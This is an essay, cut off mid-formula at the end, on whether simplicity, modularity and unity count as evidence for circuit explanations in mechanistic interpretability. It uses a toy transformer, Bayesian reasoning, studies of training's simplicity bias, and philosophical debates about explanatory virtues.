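# How simplicity, modularity and unity bear on the credibility of circuit explanations of neural networks

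## Circuit explanations and the virtues claimed for them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, which a training procedure tunes until the function does some task well. Nobody writes down how the trained network does the task, so researchers have to work it out. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to do this by examining and altering the network's internal activity. Much of its output consists of circuit explanations, which are claims that a small set of the network's parts, connected in a particular way, produces a particular behaviour.

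Researchers often recommend a circuit explanation because it is simple, because its parts have separate jobs, or because it covers many behaviours. Philosophers of science call these features explanatory virtues, and disagree about whether they indicate truth or are only convenient. The disagreement matters in practice for neural networks because several circuit explanations can pass the same tests for the same behaviour, so a researcher who wants to accept one of them needs a further reason.

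### A small invented circuit

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the transformer, the design that most language models share. A transformer turns each word of a text into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one word's position to another's. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which are banks of simple units called neurons, transform the information at each position separately. Every component reads from a running total, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. Because the outputs add up, a researcher can remove one and see what difference it makes. The survey defines a circuit as a part of this computation, made up of some of the components and the connections that carry information between them.

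A toy transformer might have two layers, each with four attention heads and one MLP block, for ten components in all. After "The keys near the door", it might give "are" a higher score than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. One possible circuit explanation is that the MLP block in layer 1 marks each noun as singular or plural by its ending, one attention head in layer 2 carries the first noun's mark to the last position, and the MLP block in layer 2 turns a plural mark into a higher score for "are". In this explanation, the other seven components play no part.

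To test the head's share in this, a researcher can ablate it, which means removing its contribution or replacing it with a neutral value such as the head's average output over many prompts. Patching is a little more elaborate. The researcher runs the toy on "The key near the door", saves the head's output, and then runs "The keys near the door" with the saved output in place of the head's own. In both tests the effect is a difference,

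$$\text{effect} = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{altered run}),$$

where $M$ could be the score of "are" minus the score of "is". Say $M$ is 4 in the normal run, 1 after ablation and −3 after patching. The effects are then 3 and 7, and the patching result is the more telling one: with an output from a singular sentence in the head's place, the toy switches to "is".

The same tools can test the circuit as a whole. The circuit is necessary if disrupting its three components ruins the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when the researcher overwrites the other seven with activity from the "key" prompt. Stricter versions of these tests are completeness, which requires that the circuit leave out nothing that matters, and minimality, which requires that it have no idle components. For real circuits, Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient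 all at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the behaviour.

So far the tests have only located parts. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does, and both of these from showing how the components depend on one another. In the toy example, the patching result fits two accounts equally well. On the marking account, given above, the head carries the mark "plural". On the lookup account, the head carries the noun itself, "keys", and the MLP block in layer 2 holds a stored list of the nouns that take "are". To tell them apart, a researcher could patch in the head's output from "The dogs near the door". Both accounts predict that "are" keeps its lead. On the marking account, the activity inside the MLP block should also hardly change, since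 both nouns are marked plural, whereas on the lookup account the block should now respond with the entry for "dogs".

A correct account of what each part does can still leave out how the parts are arranged. Suppose a duplicate head in layer 2 carries the same mark. Ablating either head alone then has little effect, but ablating both destroys the behaviour, so a researcher who ablates heads one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Hu and colleagues give a real example from neuroscience. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, a region of motor cortex in each half of its brain holds activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced the region in one half, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. The two halves were coupled and partly redundant, which a list of active parts would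 not have shown.

### Matching the outputs and matching the steps

Suppose that the toy's vocabulary contains a thousand nouns and that the marking and lookup accounts predict the same verb for each. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two senses in which such accounts can be faithful. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate states it predicts at each layer match the network's actual intermediate activity. The two accounts are equally faithful in the behavioural sense, but at most one can be fully faithful in the explanatory sense, because they disagree about what the head in layer 2 passes on.

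Explanatory faithfulness presupposes something definite inside the network for the explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is a unique thing of this kind. They adapt an old argument for believing in successful scientific theories. If an explanation keeps predicting a network's activity at every layer, they argue, it would be close to a miracle if the explanation were badly wrong. They concede that the statistical tests researchers run may be much too weak to support that conclusion. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt the uniqueness. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without supposing that one of these is the true level, and a network may likewise allow several good ways of dividing it up. The two positions are less opposed than they look, because whether the head in layer 2 passes on a mark or a noun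 is a question of fact even if a description in terms of single neurons would be just as legitimate.

### Why a perfect fit does not settle the choice

For any network and any input, the complete record of the computation is an explanation that never fails. If the toy model uses 64 numbers for each word and its MLP blocks are four times as wide, processing the five words of "The keys near the door" takes roughly half a million multiplications, few enough to print. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the straightforward explanation and point out that it amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output. It is behaviourally faithful, and because it reproduces every intermediate number, it is also explanatorily faithful, at least on a literal reading of the definition.

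The full trace also explains very little. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, judge it against a list of criteria. It meets those for accuracy, consistency, falsifiability and causal detail, but it isn't simple, because it compresses nothing. It also doesn't connect cases, because it treats every input separately, so the trace for "keys" doesn't show how the network handles "dogs". It yields no new predictions, and its success depends little on its details, since a slight change to a single weight typically leaves the network's performance unchanged. If accuracy were the only standard, no explanation could be better than the trace, and every circuit explanation that left out a component with some small effect would be worse.

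In practice, researchers' reasoning resembles what philosophers call inference to the best explanation. In the toy example, the verb agrees with the first noun, patching the head flips the verb, and ablating the first MLP block scrambles it. The marking account would explain all three observations better than any available rival, so researchers would infer that it is probably true.

Unlike a deduction, this argument can have true premises and a false conclusion, and it has two weak points. First, the word "available" limits the comparison to rivals that somebody has thought of, and the best of a poor set may still be false. Second, "as well" needs a standard, and the full trace shows that fit alone is not enough, so researchers also appeal to the virtues. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, describes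 two ways to use them. A researcher may use a virtue to restrict which explanations count as candidates, for instance by considering only circuits of five components or fewer, or to set a prior, the probability that each candidate has before the evidence comes in. Enough evidence can overturn a nonzero prior, but no amount of evidence will select an explanation that the researcher excluded at the start. The paper therefore recommends that researchers report such a restriction as an assumption, not a finding.

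### Virtues that disagree

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define several measures of simplicity in their Explanatory Virtues Framework. One of them, parsimony, is the number of entities an explanation posits. The marking account needs three components and the lookup account needs two, the head and the last block, so the lookup account is more parsimonious. Both authors regard the measure as slippery, because it is often unclear what counts as one entity and because an intricate entity counts the same as a trivial one. In the toy, the last block counts as one entity whether it reacts to a single mark or stores a thousand nouns.

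Description length is the number of bits needed to state the explanation, given what the reader already accepts. By this measure the order reverses, and the marking account is simpler. Once everyone agrees on an order for the thousand nouns, the stored list takes one bit per noun, singular or plural, so 1,000 bits. For the marking account, suppose that the rule "plural if it ends in s" takes 100 bits to state and has 20 exceptions, such as "children" and "lens". Picking out one noun from a thousand takes about 10 bits, so the exceptions add about 200 bits, for a total of around 300. (Both accounts must also name their components, but that takes only a few bits each.) However, the stored list obeys the same rule, so a clever writer could compress it. For this reason there is a further measure, the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation, and by that measure the two accounts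 are nearly equal. The comparison therefore comes out differently under each of the three measures, though all three are reasonable readings of "simpler".

Sometimes a measure ranks two circuits equally. If the toy has the twin heads described earlier, a circuit with one twin is the same size as a circuit with the other, so a preference for small circuits gives no reason to pick either. A researcher who finds a circuit by deleting components one at a time may not notice the tie, because the order of deletion determines which twin remains. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist for claims to have found a minimal circuit, and one item is whether the search explored such ties. If it did not, the reported circuit may be one of several equally plausible ones.

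Unity concerns how many observations one account ties together. Let the toy also continue "The keys near the door are missing, and Ann wants" with "them" in preference to "it". Perhaps one head supplies the plural mark for both the verb and the pronoun, or perhaps each choice has a head of its own. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure the tying together by comparing how probable an explanation $E$ makes the observations jointly with how probable it makes them one at a time:

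$$\log_2 \frac{P(x_1, x_2 \mid E)}{P(x_1 \mid E)\,P(x_2 \mid E)}.$$

They call this quantity co-explanation when it concerns observations already made, and unification when it is averaged over possible observations. Suppose a researcher takes the verb head's output from a random prompt, equally likely to be singular or plural, and patches it in at both places where the toy model produces a singular or plural word. On the one-head account, "are" and "them" each have probability ½ but always occur together, so their joint probability is ½, twice the ¼ it would be if they were independent. The logarithm of that ratio is 1 bit. On the two-head account, the verb varies but the pronoun stays the same, so the logarithm is 0.

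Modularity, the degree to which parts have separate jobs, supports the opposite conclusion in at least one of its two senses. Parts are independent if a researcher can change one without altering how the others work, and dedicated if each serves a single task. The shared head is not dedicated, but it may still be independent, since someone could retrain the last block to write "were" for "are" without changing the head. A part can also be dedicated without being independent. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers ablate attention heads in real networks, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input. A head could therefore serve only one task and yet be impossible to remove without changing what later components do.

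Usage in the field does not settle what "modular" means. When Ayonrinde and Jaburi call for modular explanations, they mean explanations built from units that recur across many tasks. Their example is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came next. This sense of modularity is close to the opposite of dedication, and it is compatible with unity. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a network "is modular" unless its author specifies which property is meant.

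### More likely to be true, or easier to use

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "explanatory virtues" strictly, for features of an explanation that reliably indicate its truth, and "explanatory values" for features that scientists prize in practice, whether or not they are evidence of truth. They count simplicity and unity as virtues and refer readers to the philosopher Samuel Schindler for the detailed argument.

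Small circuits are easier for people to understand, which is a reason to prize them that has nothing to do with whether they are true. According to studies that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites, people can run a model in their heads only if it has a handful of interacting components. Nothing in training holds a network to that limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, lists faithfulness and legibility as separate requirements and warns that a faithful circuit can be too large to understand. Barez and colleagues see the opposite problem in current practice, where evaluations that look mainly at how understandable an explanation is reward persuasive ones.

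Usefulness also depends on the purpose. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, a rough account can be enough for someone who wants to nudge a network's behaviour, but not for someone who has to guarantee it. A very small circuit may be a drawback when a guarantee is needed. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that a minimal explanation may omit parts that matter only on rare inputs, including a pathway that becomes active only under unusual or hostile prompts.

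Williams and colleagues would not draw the line so sharply. In their view, researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by how well it mirrors the network's "real" structure. But someone still has to check that the support is genuine. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the practical outlook but objects that a spurious finding can pass a usefulness test if nobody compares the result with a suitable baseline, such as the same analysis on a network with random weights. Also, much of what makes an explanation handy has nothing to do with prediction. A teacher with ten minutes to spare would reasonably present the marking account instead of the half-million multiplications, without believing that the toy's other seven components are idle.

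## Whether simplicity and modularity are evidence of truth

The teacher's reason for choosing the marking account has to do with the length of the lesson, so it gives nobody grounds to believe the account. Simplicity counts as evidence only if it changes how probable an explanation is, and Bayes' rule leaves two places where it could do that. For rival explanations $H_1$ and $H_2$ and evidence $E$,

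$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}.$$

The left side is the posterior odds, or how many times more probable $H_1$ is than $H_2$ given the evidence. On the right, the first ratio compares the likelihoods (how probable each explanation makes the evidence) and the second compares the priors. Simplicity could therefore raise an explanation's likelihood by making its predictions more specific. It could also raise the explanation's prior if trained networks tend to contain simple mechanisms.

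### Sharp predictions

Suppose a researcher ablates four attention heads, one at a time, and notes each time whether the behaviour suffers. There are $2^4 = 16$ possible patterns of damage. On a rigid account, only the second head matters, so the researcher gives a probability of 0.8 to the pattern in which only that ablation does damage, and leaves 0.2 for the other fifteen in case of noise. On a flexible account, any combination of heads might matter, and each pattern gets 1/16. If only the second ablation does damage, the likelihood ratio is

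$$\frac{0.8}{1/16} = 12.8.$$

A researcher who began with even odds should now give the rigid account a probability of about 93 percent, and one who began at 20 to 1 against it should give it about 39 percent. Any other pattern would have lowered the odds of the rigid account by a factor of nearly 5.

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook, follows the physicist David MacKay in treating this effect as Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simpler hypotheses. On this view, the razor is already part of Bayesian inference, so there is no need to add a prior that favours simplicity. *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* uses the example of Galileo's law of falling bodies, which makes distance a quadratic function of time with three adjustable numbers. A law with ten adjustable numbers would fit the same measurements at least as well. But it would also fit many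 measurements that nobody has made, so it must spread its probability more thinly.

The factor of 12.8, though, came from the sharpness of the prediction. An account with fifty components would get the same factor if it gave the observed pattern a probability of 0.8, and a simple but vague account would get no advantage. The prediction also has to come before the result. There are sixteen rigid accounts of this kind, one for each pattern, and someone who picks the matching one after seeing the result should first have divided the prior among all sixteen. That reduces the factor to 12.8/16, or 0.8, which is no advantage. Circuit researchers face the same problem whenever they choose a circuit because of its ablation results and then cite those results as support for it.

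### The black box

The other route is harder to defend, because it requires a reason to expect simplicity before looking. Roger White, in *Why favour simplicity?* (2005), tried to show that a very modest assumption is enough. White imagines a sealed box with a dial and a pointer. Somebody has tried a few dial settings, and many functions fit the readings. Smith (2008), in *Oversimplification*, reconstructs the argument for betting on a simple one. The more complex the machine in the box, the more functions it might be computing, so each function gets a smaller share of the probability. If $M_i$ means that the machine has complexity $i$, and $c(f)$ is the least complexity that can produce the function $f$, then

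$$P(f) = \sum_{i \ge c(f)} P(f \mid M_i)\,P(M_i).$$

Suppose machines come in three grades, which can compute 2, 10 and 50 functions, and each grade can compute everything the grade below it can. If the grades are equally probable, and the functions within each grade are too, then each of the two simplest functions has probability $\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{50}\right) \approx 0.21$. Each of the forty functions that only the top grade can compute has probability $\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{50} \approx 0.007$, about 31 times less.

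White makes the modest assumption that the machine is not considerably more likely to be complex than simple. Smith finds it puzzling that the argument needs this, since a simple function gets every share of probability that a complex one gets, plus some extra. The assumption may be needed because it affects the size of the simple function's advantage. With 98 percent of the prior on the top grade of complexity and 1 percent on each of the others, the simple function still leads, but only by about 1.3 to 1. The size of the lead matters a good deal to anyone weighing simplicity against ablation results.

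Smith's more damaging objection is to spreading the probability evenly among grades of machine first, rather than directly among the fifty functions. If all fifty functions start out equally probable, the advantage disappears. White compares the case to guessing how many children a new neighbour has, where nobody would start by counting the ways to distribute children among the rooms of the house. Smith points out that with two dice people do count the 36 arrangements, not the 11 possible totals. Smith also doubts that either kind of complexity is well defined. Two irregular gears are only two parts but can produce an enormously complicated function, and $y = 2x$ looks less simple in polar coordinates.

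For a sealed box, that objection seems to me hard to answer, but a neural network isn't a sealed box in this respect.

 Training starts from weights drawn at random from a known distribution, and that distribution settles how to spread the probability.

### What training favours

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured the spread directly. Their main test case was a network with seven binary inputs, one binary output and ten layers of 40 units each. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, possible functions. They drew the weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time. They measured a function's complexity $K$ by writing its 128 outputs as a string and estimating how far the string could be compressed. The probability of a function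 fell roughly exponentially as $K$ rose.

A correlation between this bias toward simple functions and good performance could have some other cause, so they also varied the bias. In networks with the tanh activation function, widening the spread of the initial weights weakens the bias. They trained a strongly biased and a weakly biased network on 64 of the 128 inputs until neither made an error, from 1,000 random starts, and tested them on the remaining 64. The strongly biased network made far fewer mistakes on simple target functions. The gap narrowed as the targets grew more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex targets. A learner with no bias, choosing at random among the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training data, would do no better than chance.

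Even in the weakly biased network, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so a prior has to fall about as fast, like $2^{-K}$ for complexity $K$, to keep complex functions from taking up most of the total probability. When they multiplied the measured prior by an estimate of the likelihood, the result closely matched the functions that training found. Larger networks trained on two standard sets of images showed the same trends, though the likelihood could not be calculated for them.

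All this treats training as a random choice among the weight settings that fit the data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested how good this approximation is. Using a sampling method from statistical physics, they estimated how well random weights that fit the training images perfectly would do on new images, and compared this with ordinary gradient training. Across three small architectures and two sets of images, the advantage of gradient training generally shrank as the number of training images rose from 30 to 600. So with little data, the training procedure seems to add a bias that a prior over random weights leaves out.

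### From a simple function to a simple mechanism

Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity of the table of inputs and outputs. The marking and lookup accounts give the same verb for every noun, so they have the same table, and a prior over functions cannot favour either. White's black box has the same limit. An elaborate machine can compute a simple function, even though a complex function may require a complex machine.

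*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes four noisy units that feed back into one another and have exactly the same input-output behaviour, at a chosen delay, as a chain in which signals only move forward. Recording only inputs and outputs at that delay cannot distinguish the two designs, however many trials are run, but recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of one design in about 17 trials. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) similarly finds that deep linear networks that compute the same function can differ in their internal representations and in their sensitivity to noise.

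A preference for simple mechanisms therefore needs its own evidence, and there is some. According to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), recurrent networks trained on neuroscience tasks tend to use a minimal set of dynamical structures and reuse them where possible. This tendency can be so strong that separately trained networks end up with effectively the same solution. However, the tasks are small and the networks are not transformers.

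There is also a theoretical argument, but the simplicity it favours may not be the kind that circuit researchers want. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, study Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, and allow each instruction a small chance of being misread. Take two programs, $M_1$ and $M_2$, that both give the right output every time. After $n$ observations, and leaving aside lower-order terms, their posterior probabilities (strictly, those of small neighbourhoods around them) stand in the ratio

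$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid \text{data})}{P(M_2 \mid \text{data})} \approx n^{\lambda_2 - \lambda_1}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, which tends to be lower when more of the possible small changes to a program leave its output almost unchanged. With 10,000 observations and a difference of 0.5 in $\lambda$, the ratio is 100 to 1, even though the programs behave identically.

A solution with a low $\lambda$ can still have many parts. Murfet and Troiani show that error correction limits how high $\lambda$ can be, and error correction usually takes extra machinery. By analogy, training might favour a toy transformer with a duplicate head over one without, because damage to either copy would do little harm. Such a preference for robustness would count against the smallest circuit. The analogy is only suggestive, since their result concerns Turing machines and they offer its extension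 to neural networks as a hypothesis. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still lists as an open question whether deep networks minimise any precise kind of complexity, and if so, which.

There is decent evidence that training favours simple functions, and much less evidence that it favours small circuits. Even if training were proven to favour small circuits, we could not always use size to choose between candidate circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports several circuits for the same task in a language model that are all sparse and faithful but overlap very little.

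### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw their framework from four traditions. They take accuracy, precision and prior probability from the Bayesian tradition, and consistency, fruitfulness and simplicity from Thomas Kuhn's list of what scientists look for in a theory. For simplicity, they offer the three measures that rank the marking and lookup accounts differently: number of entities, description length and length of the shortest program. They take the appeal to general laws from Carl Hempel, and the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary from the physicist David Deutsch. Greek myth explains winter by the goddess Demeter's sadness, but a different goddess or a different grief would explain it equally well. The astronomical explanation of the seasons is harder to vary because changing the tilt of the Earth's axis also changes what the explanation predicts.

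They make Deutsch's idea precise with a score,

$$hv(E) = \log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that explanation $E$ gives to the data and $k(E)$ is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if every small edit lowers the score. In the toy example, each exception to the rule "plural if it ends in s" costs the marking account about 10 bits. Suppose the account gives a probability of 0.99 to the verb it predicts. Without the exception for "lens", it would lose $\log_2(0.99/0.01) \approx 6.6$ bits each time the word came up. If "lens" occurs once in the data, deleting the exception raises the score; if it occurs twice, the exception pays for itself.

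If an explanation's prior probability halves with every bit of complexity, then by Bayes' rule this score, $\log_2 \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E)$, is the logarithm of its posterior probability, up to a constant. The score is therefore a guide to truth to the extent that such a prior is justified. Mingard and colleagues found a prior of roughly this shape over functions, whereas $k(E)$ measures the complexity of an account of the mechanism. The test also compares an explanation only with its near neighbours, so the marking and lookup accounts could both be hard to vary, if each beats all of its own near neighbours.

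Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from Samuel Schindler a related test for repairs to an explanation. Suppose ablating the head that carries the plural mark has no effect, and a defender of the marking account adds a backup head to explain why. The addition is ad hoc if neither the account nor anything already accepted about such networks gives a reason to expect a backup.

They also rate four methods by how well each takes the virtues into account:

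- Clustering sorts inputs or internal activity into groups and lets a typical member stand for each group. It rates poorly on giving a causal, step-by-step account.
- Sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few recurring features, rate moderately on the same point, because the features can be part of a causal account without supplying one.
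- Circuit analysis rates well on causal steps but only moderately on simplicity, and poorly on general laws. Researchers mostly study one circuit at a time and give no special credit to circuits that share parts.
- Compact proofs turn an explanation into a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. A better explanation gives a tighter bound from a cheaper proof. The method comes out well, though nobody yet knows how to get useful bounds for much larger models.

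These ratings can't test the premise that virtues indicate truth, because they record which virtues a method rewards, not how often its explanations turned out to be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely mainly on Schindler and on an appeal to the reader's agreement to support that premise. Bayes' rule supports it for accuracy and precision. For simplicity, one could argue that since science has succeeded and scientists prefer simple theories, the preference probably helps. But the success might be due entirely to experiment, and mechanistic interpretability is too young to have much of a track record.

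### Objections from philosophy

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen denies that simplicity and unification are evidence of truth. According to *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (Zukerman, 2024), he classes consistency, fit with the data and empirical strength as epistemic virtues, which bear on whether a theory gets the world right. He classes simplicity, unification and explanatory power as pragmatic virtues, which give reasons to use a theory whether or not it is true. People nonetheless treat simplicity as a sign of truth. In psychological experiments on causal explanation, they gave simpler explanations a higher prior probability and accepted a more complex one only on disproportionately strong evidence. These experiments measure how strong the preference for simplicity is but don't test whether it is justified.

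The worry that the best available explanation may come from a poor set is van Fraassen's best-known argument, the "bad lot". The ablation example shows how much it can matter. Let the rigid and flexible accounts each have a prior of 0.2, and leave 0.6 for accounts that nobody has thought of. Suppose that these would, on average, give the observed pattern a probability of 0.3. The posterior probability of the rigid account is then

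$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times \frac{1}{16} + 0.6 \times 0.3} \approx 0.45.$$

It beats its only named rival by 12.8 to 1 and is still more likely false than true.

Peter Lipton, a defender of inference to the best explanation, replied that van Fraassen cannot grant that scientists rank hypotheses reliably while doubting that the hypotheses they consider include a true one. To rank hypotheses reliably, scientists need background theories that are mostly true. They accepted those theories by the same method, as the best available at the time, so at least some of the earlier sets of hypotheses must have included a true one. This reply works well for mature sciences but is weaker for circuits in language models, where the background theories are recent and disputed. Unlike physicists, though, interpretability researchers can check every possible circuit in a small enough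 network, because the number is finite.

Lipton also distinguished two senses in which an explanation can be the best. The likeliest explanation is the one best supported by the evidence, and the loveliest is the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power" is very likely but not at all lovely. Conspiracy theories are often lovely, because they tie together many facts, but seldom likely. Lipton claimed that loveliness is still a guide to likeliness, because people find it hard to assign probabilities directly and rely on explanatory considerations to do so.

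One explanation can be at least as probable as another and still be less lovely. The claim that the head in layer 2 matters follows from the marking account, so it is at least as probable as that account, but it explains much less. Someone who wanted only to avoid error would accept that claim and go no further. The conflict is less serious between incompatible, equally detailed accounts, such as marking and lookup, because neither follows from the other. Loveliness might then be a fair guide to which is true, but only if something about networks makes lovely accounts true more often. The evidence for that is the evidence about training already described.

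Clark Glymour objects to attempts to quantify the virtues. Philosophers have proposed several measures of explanatory power, unification and coherence, each computed from the probabilities that connect a theory with its data. Glymour argues that these measures fail on standard examples of scientific explanation, do not match people's actual judgements, and do not help in choosing between hypotheses. The last complaint holds for one well-known measure of explanatory power, which is based on how much a hypothesis reduces the surprise of the evidence. For a fixed body of evidence, it ranks hypotheses in the same order as their likelihoods, so a researcher who adds credit for explanatory power to the likelihood counts the same thing twice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this double counting if their Bayesian measures serve only to show where an explanation's fit comes from, but not if researchers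 also add the measures as extra credit for the explanation.

### Counting parameters

Statisticians have formulas for trading fit against simplicity, and it would be convenient if they worked for circuits. The two most common are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria,

$$\mathrm{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln \hat{L}, \qquad \mathrm{BIC} = k \ln n - 2\ln \hat{L},$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters, $n$ the number of observations and $\hat{L}$ the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting parameter values. Lower is better. Suppose a researcher fits a curve to show how a head's effect declines with distance, and wonders whether to add four parameters. Under AIC, the extra parameters must raise $\ln \hat{L}$ by more than 4. Under BIC, with 1,000 observations, they must raise it by about 14. An improvement of 8 would pass one test and fail the other. The criteria serve different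 aims, since AIC estimates how well a model will predict new data, while BIC approximates the probability that the model gives to the data as a whole, which is the likelihood route again.

Philosophers disagree about how far such criteria extend. *Curve-Fitting for Bayesians?* (2017) shows that no orthodox Bayesian prior can reproduce certain simplicity-driven ways of fitting curves. *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians* defends the Bayesian treatment against critics who think that probabilities cannot express everything that matters about a theory. A more basic difficulty is that the criteria are little help in comparing whole mechanisms, though they can apply to parts of a mechanistic model with adjustable numbers, such as the curve for the head's decline. The marking and lookup accounts differ in what the head carries and how the mechanism is organised, not in how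 many fitted numbers they contain, so it isn't clear what $k$ would count in either.

A network's parameter count is also a poor measure of its simplicity. The BIC penalty is an approximation that assumes each parameter has a separate effect on the output, but in neural networks many changes to the weights cancel out or do nothing. Murfet and Troiani use a result that replaces the penalty of $\frac{k}{2}\ln n$ with $\lambda \ln n$, where $\lambda$ can be much smaller than $k/2$. A network with a billion weights may therefore be simpler, in the sense relevant to Bayesian inference, than its size suggests.

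### Why expect separate parts?

The case for expecting modules goes back to Herbert Simon's 1962 story of two watchmakers. Their watches have 1,000 parts each, and every time they add a part there is a 1 percent chance of an interruption that makes the unfinished assembly fall apart. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly and finishes only about 44 of every million he starts. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, then joins the units in tens, and completes about nine in ten of these assemblies. Simon calculated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. If complex systems arise by piecemeal assembly, the ones that survive should mostly be made of stable units.

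Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. Interactions are strong within each unit and weak, though not absent, between units, so over short periods each unit behaves almost independently. Simon's account gives a reason to expect modules in organisms and organisations. It applies less easily to neural networks, because gradient training adjusts all the weights together and interrupting it does not undo earlier progress. In a transformer, every component can also read what any earlier component wrote to the residual stream, so the design does little to keep interactions between components weak.

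Researchers can measure whether a particular network is nearly decomposable. If two heads work separately, the damage from ablating both should be about the sum of the damage from ablating each. The toy's twin heads would fail this test. If ablating one lowers the score by 0.2, ablating the other lowers it by 0.3, and ablating both lowers it by 4, the interaction is $4 - 0.2 - 0.3 = 3.5$. This is far larger than either separate effect, and it counts against an account that gives the two heads independent jobs. A modular account rules out such results, so it gains support when they don't appear, just as the rigid account did.

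In 1993, William Bechtel and Robert Richardson treated decomposition as a heuristic, a starting point that often works but sometimes misleads. In one of their cases, fermentation, Eduard Buchner showed in 1897 that a yeast extract with no living cells could still ferment sugar, and he credited a single enzyme, zymase. Biochemists later found about a dozen enzymes acting in sequence, linked by small molecules that some reactions consume and others restore. Buchner had correctly located the process in the extract but was wrong to assign it to one part. His error was still useful, because the attempt to isolate zymase helped reveal the rest of the system. Bechtel and Richardson thought that the neural networks of their day might resist decomposition altogether, since no unit seemed to have a recognisable function of its own.

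*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a distinction that helps show when a preference for few, separate parts is useful. If several explanations fit only because there is too little data to tell them apart, restricting the candidates, for instance to minimal ones, can help. But a network may contain several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour. Insisting on a minimal account will then discard a real mechanism, and the remedy is more targeted interventions.

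In 1999, Daniel Hausman and James Woodward defended a version of a stronger claim, that causal systems have to be modular. They argued that if each equation in a causal model describes a distinct mechanism, it should be possible in principle to disrupt one mechanism without changing the others. Otherwise it is hard to see what makes the mechanisms distinct. Nancy Cartwright objected that many ordinary causal systems fail this test. In a carburettor, the geometry of a single chamber helps determine several causal relations at once, so reshaping the chamber to change one of them changes the others too. The relations are still causal, and an engineer can still understand them. Hausman and Woodward can reply that equations nobody could disrupt separately do not describe separate mechanisms, but to Cartwright this looks like making modularity true by definition.

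Transformers provide examples for both sides. When a researcher overwrites a head's output, every other component keeps its weights and applies the same rule to whatever it receives. Later heads may produce different outputs, and may even compensate for the missing one, but their rules don't change. At this level the network is modular in Hausman and Woodward's sense, and patching experiments depend on that modularity. Editing the weights is more like reshaping the carburettor, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position in the text. Someone who retrains the toy's first MLP block to mark "keys" as singular when it is the second word will usually also change how the block treats "keys" everywhere else.

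## How unity and other accepted explanations change the weighing

A researcher can judge an explanation's simplicity from one behaviour but needs at least two to judge its unity, which depends on whether someone who knows one observation could use the explanation to predict another.

### Unity inside the likelihood

*From Probability to Consilience* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2020) proposed the two measures of unity, co-explanation and unification, that Ayonrinde and Jaburi later applied to neural networks. Both measures extend from two observations to any number, with the product of the observations' separate probabilities in the denominator. Unification is the average value co-explanation would have if the explanation were true.

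Suppose a researcher gives the toy transformer many sentences about sheep. The word has the same form in the singular and the plural, so the toy has to guess, and it picks the plural verb in half the sentences and the plural pronoun in half. On a shared account, both choices depend on a single mark, so they agree in 95 percent of sentences. On a separate account, the toy reaches each choice by its own route, and the two agree only by chance. The shared account gives "are" and "them" a joint probability of 0.475, where independence would give 0.25, so the co-explanation is $\log_2 1.9 \approx 0.93$ bits. For a mismatch such as "are" with "it", it is $\log_2 0.1 \approx -3.32$ bits. The unification of the shared account is then

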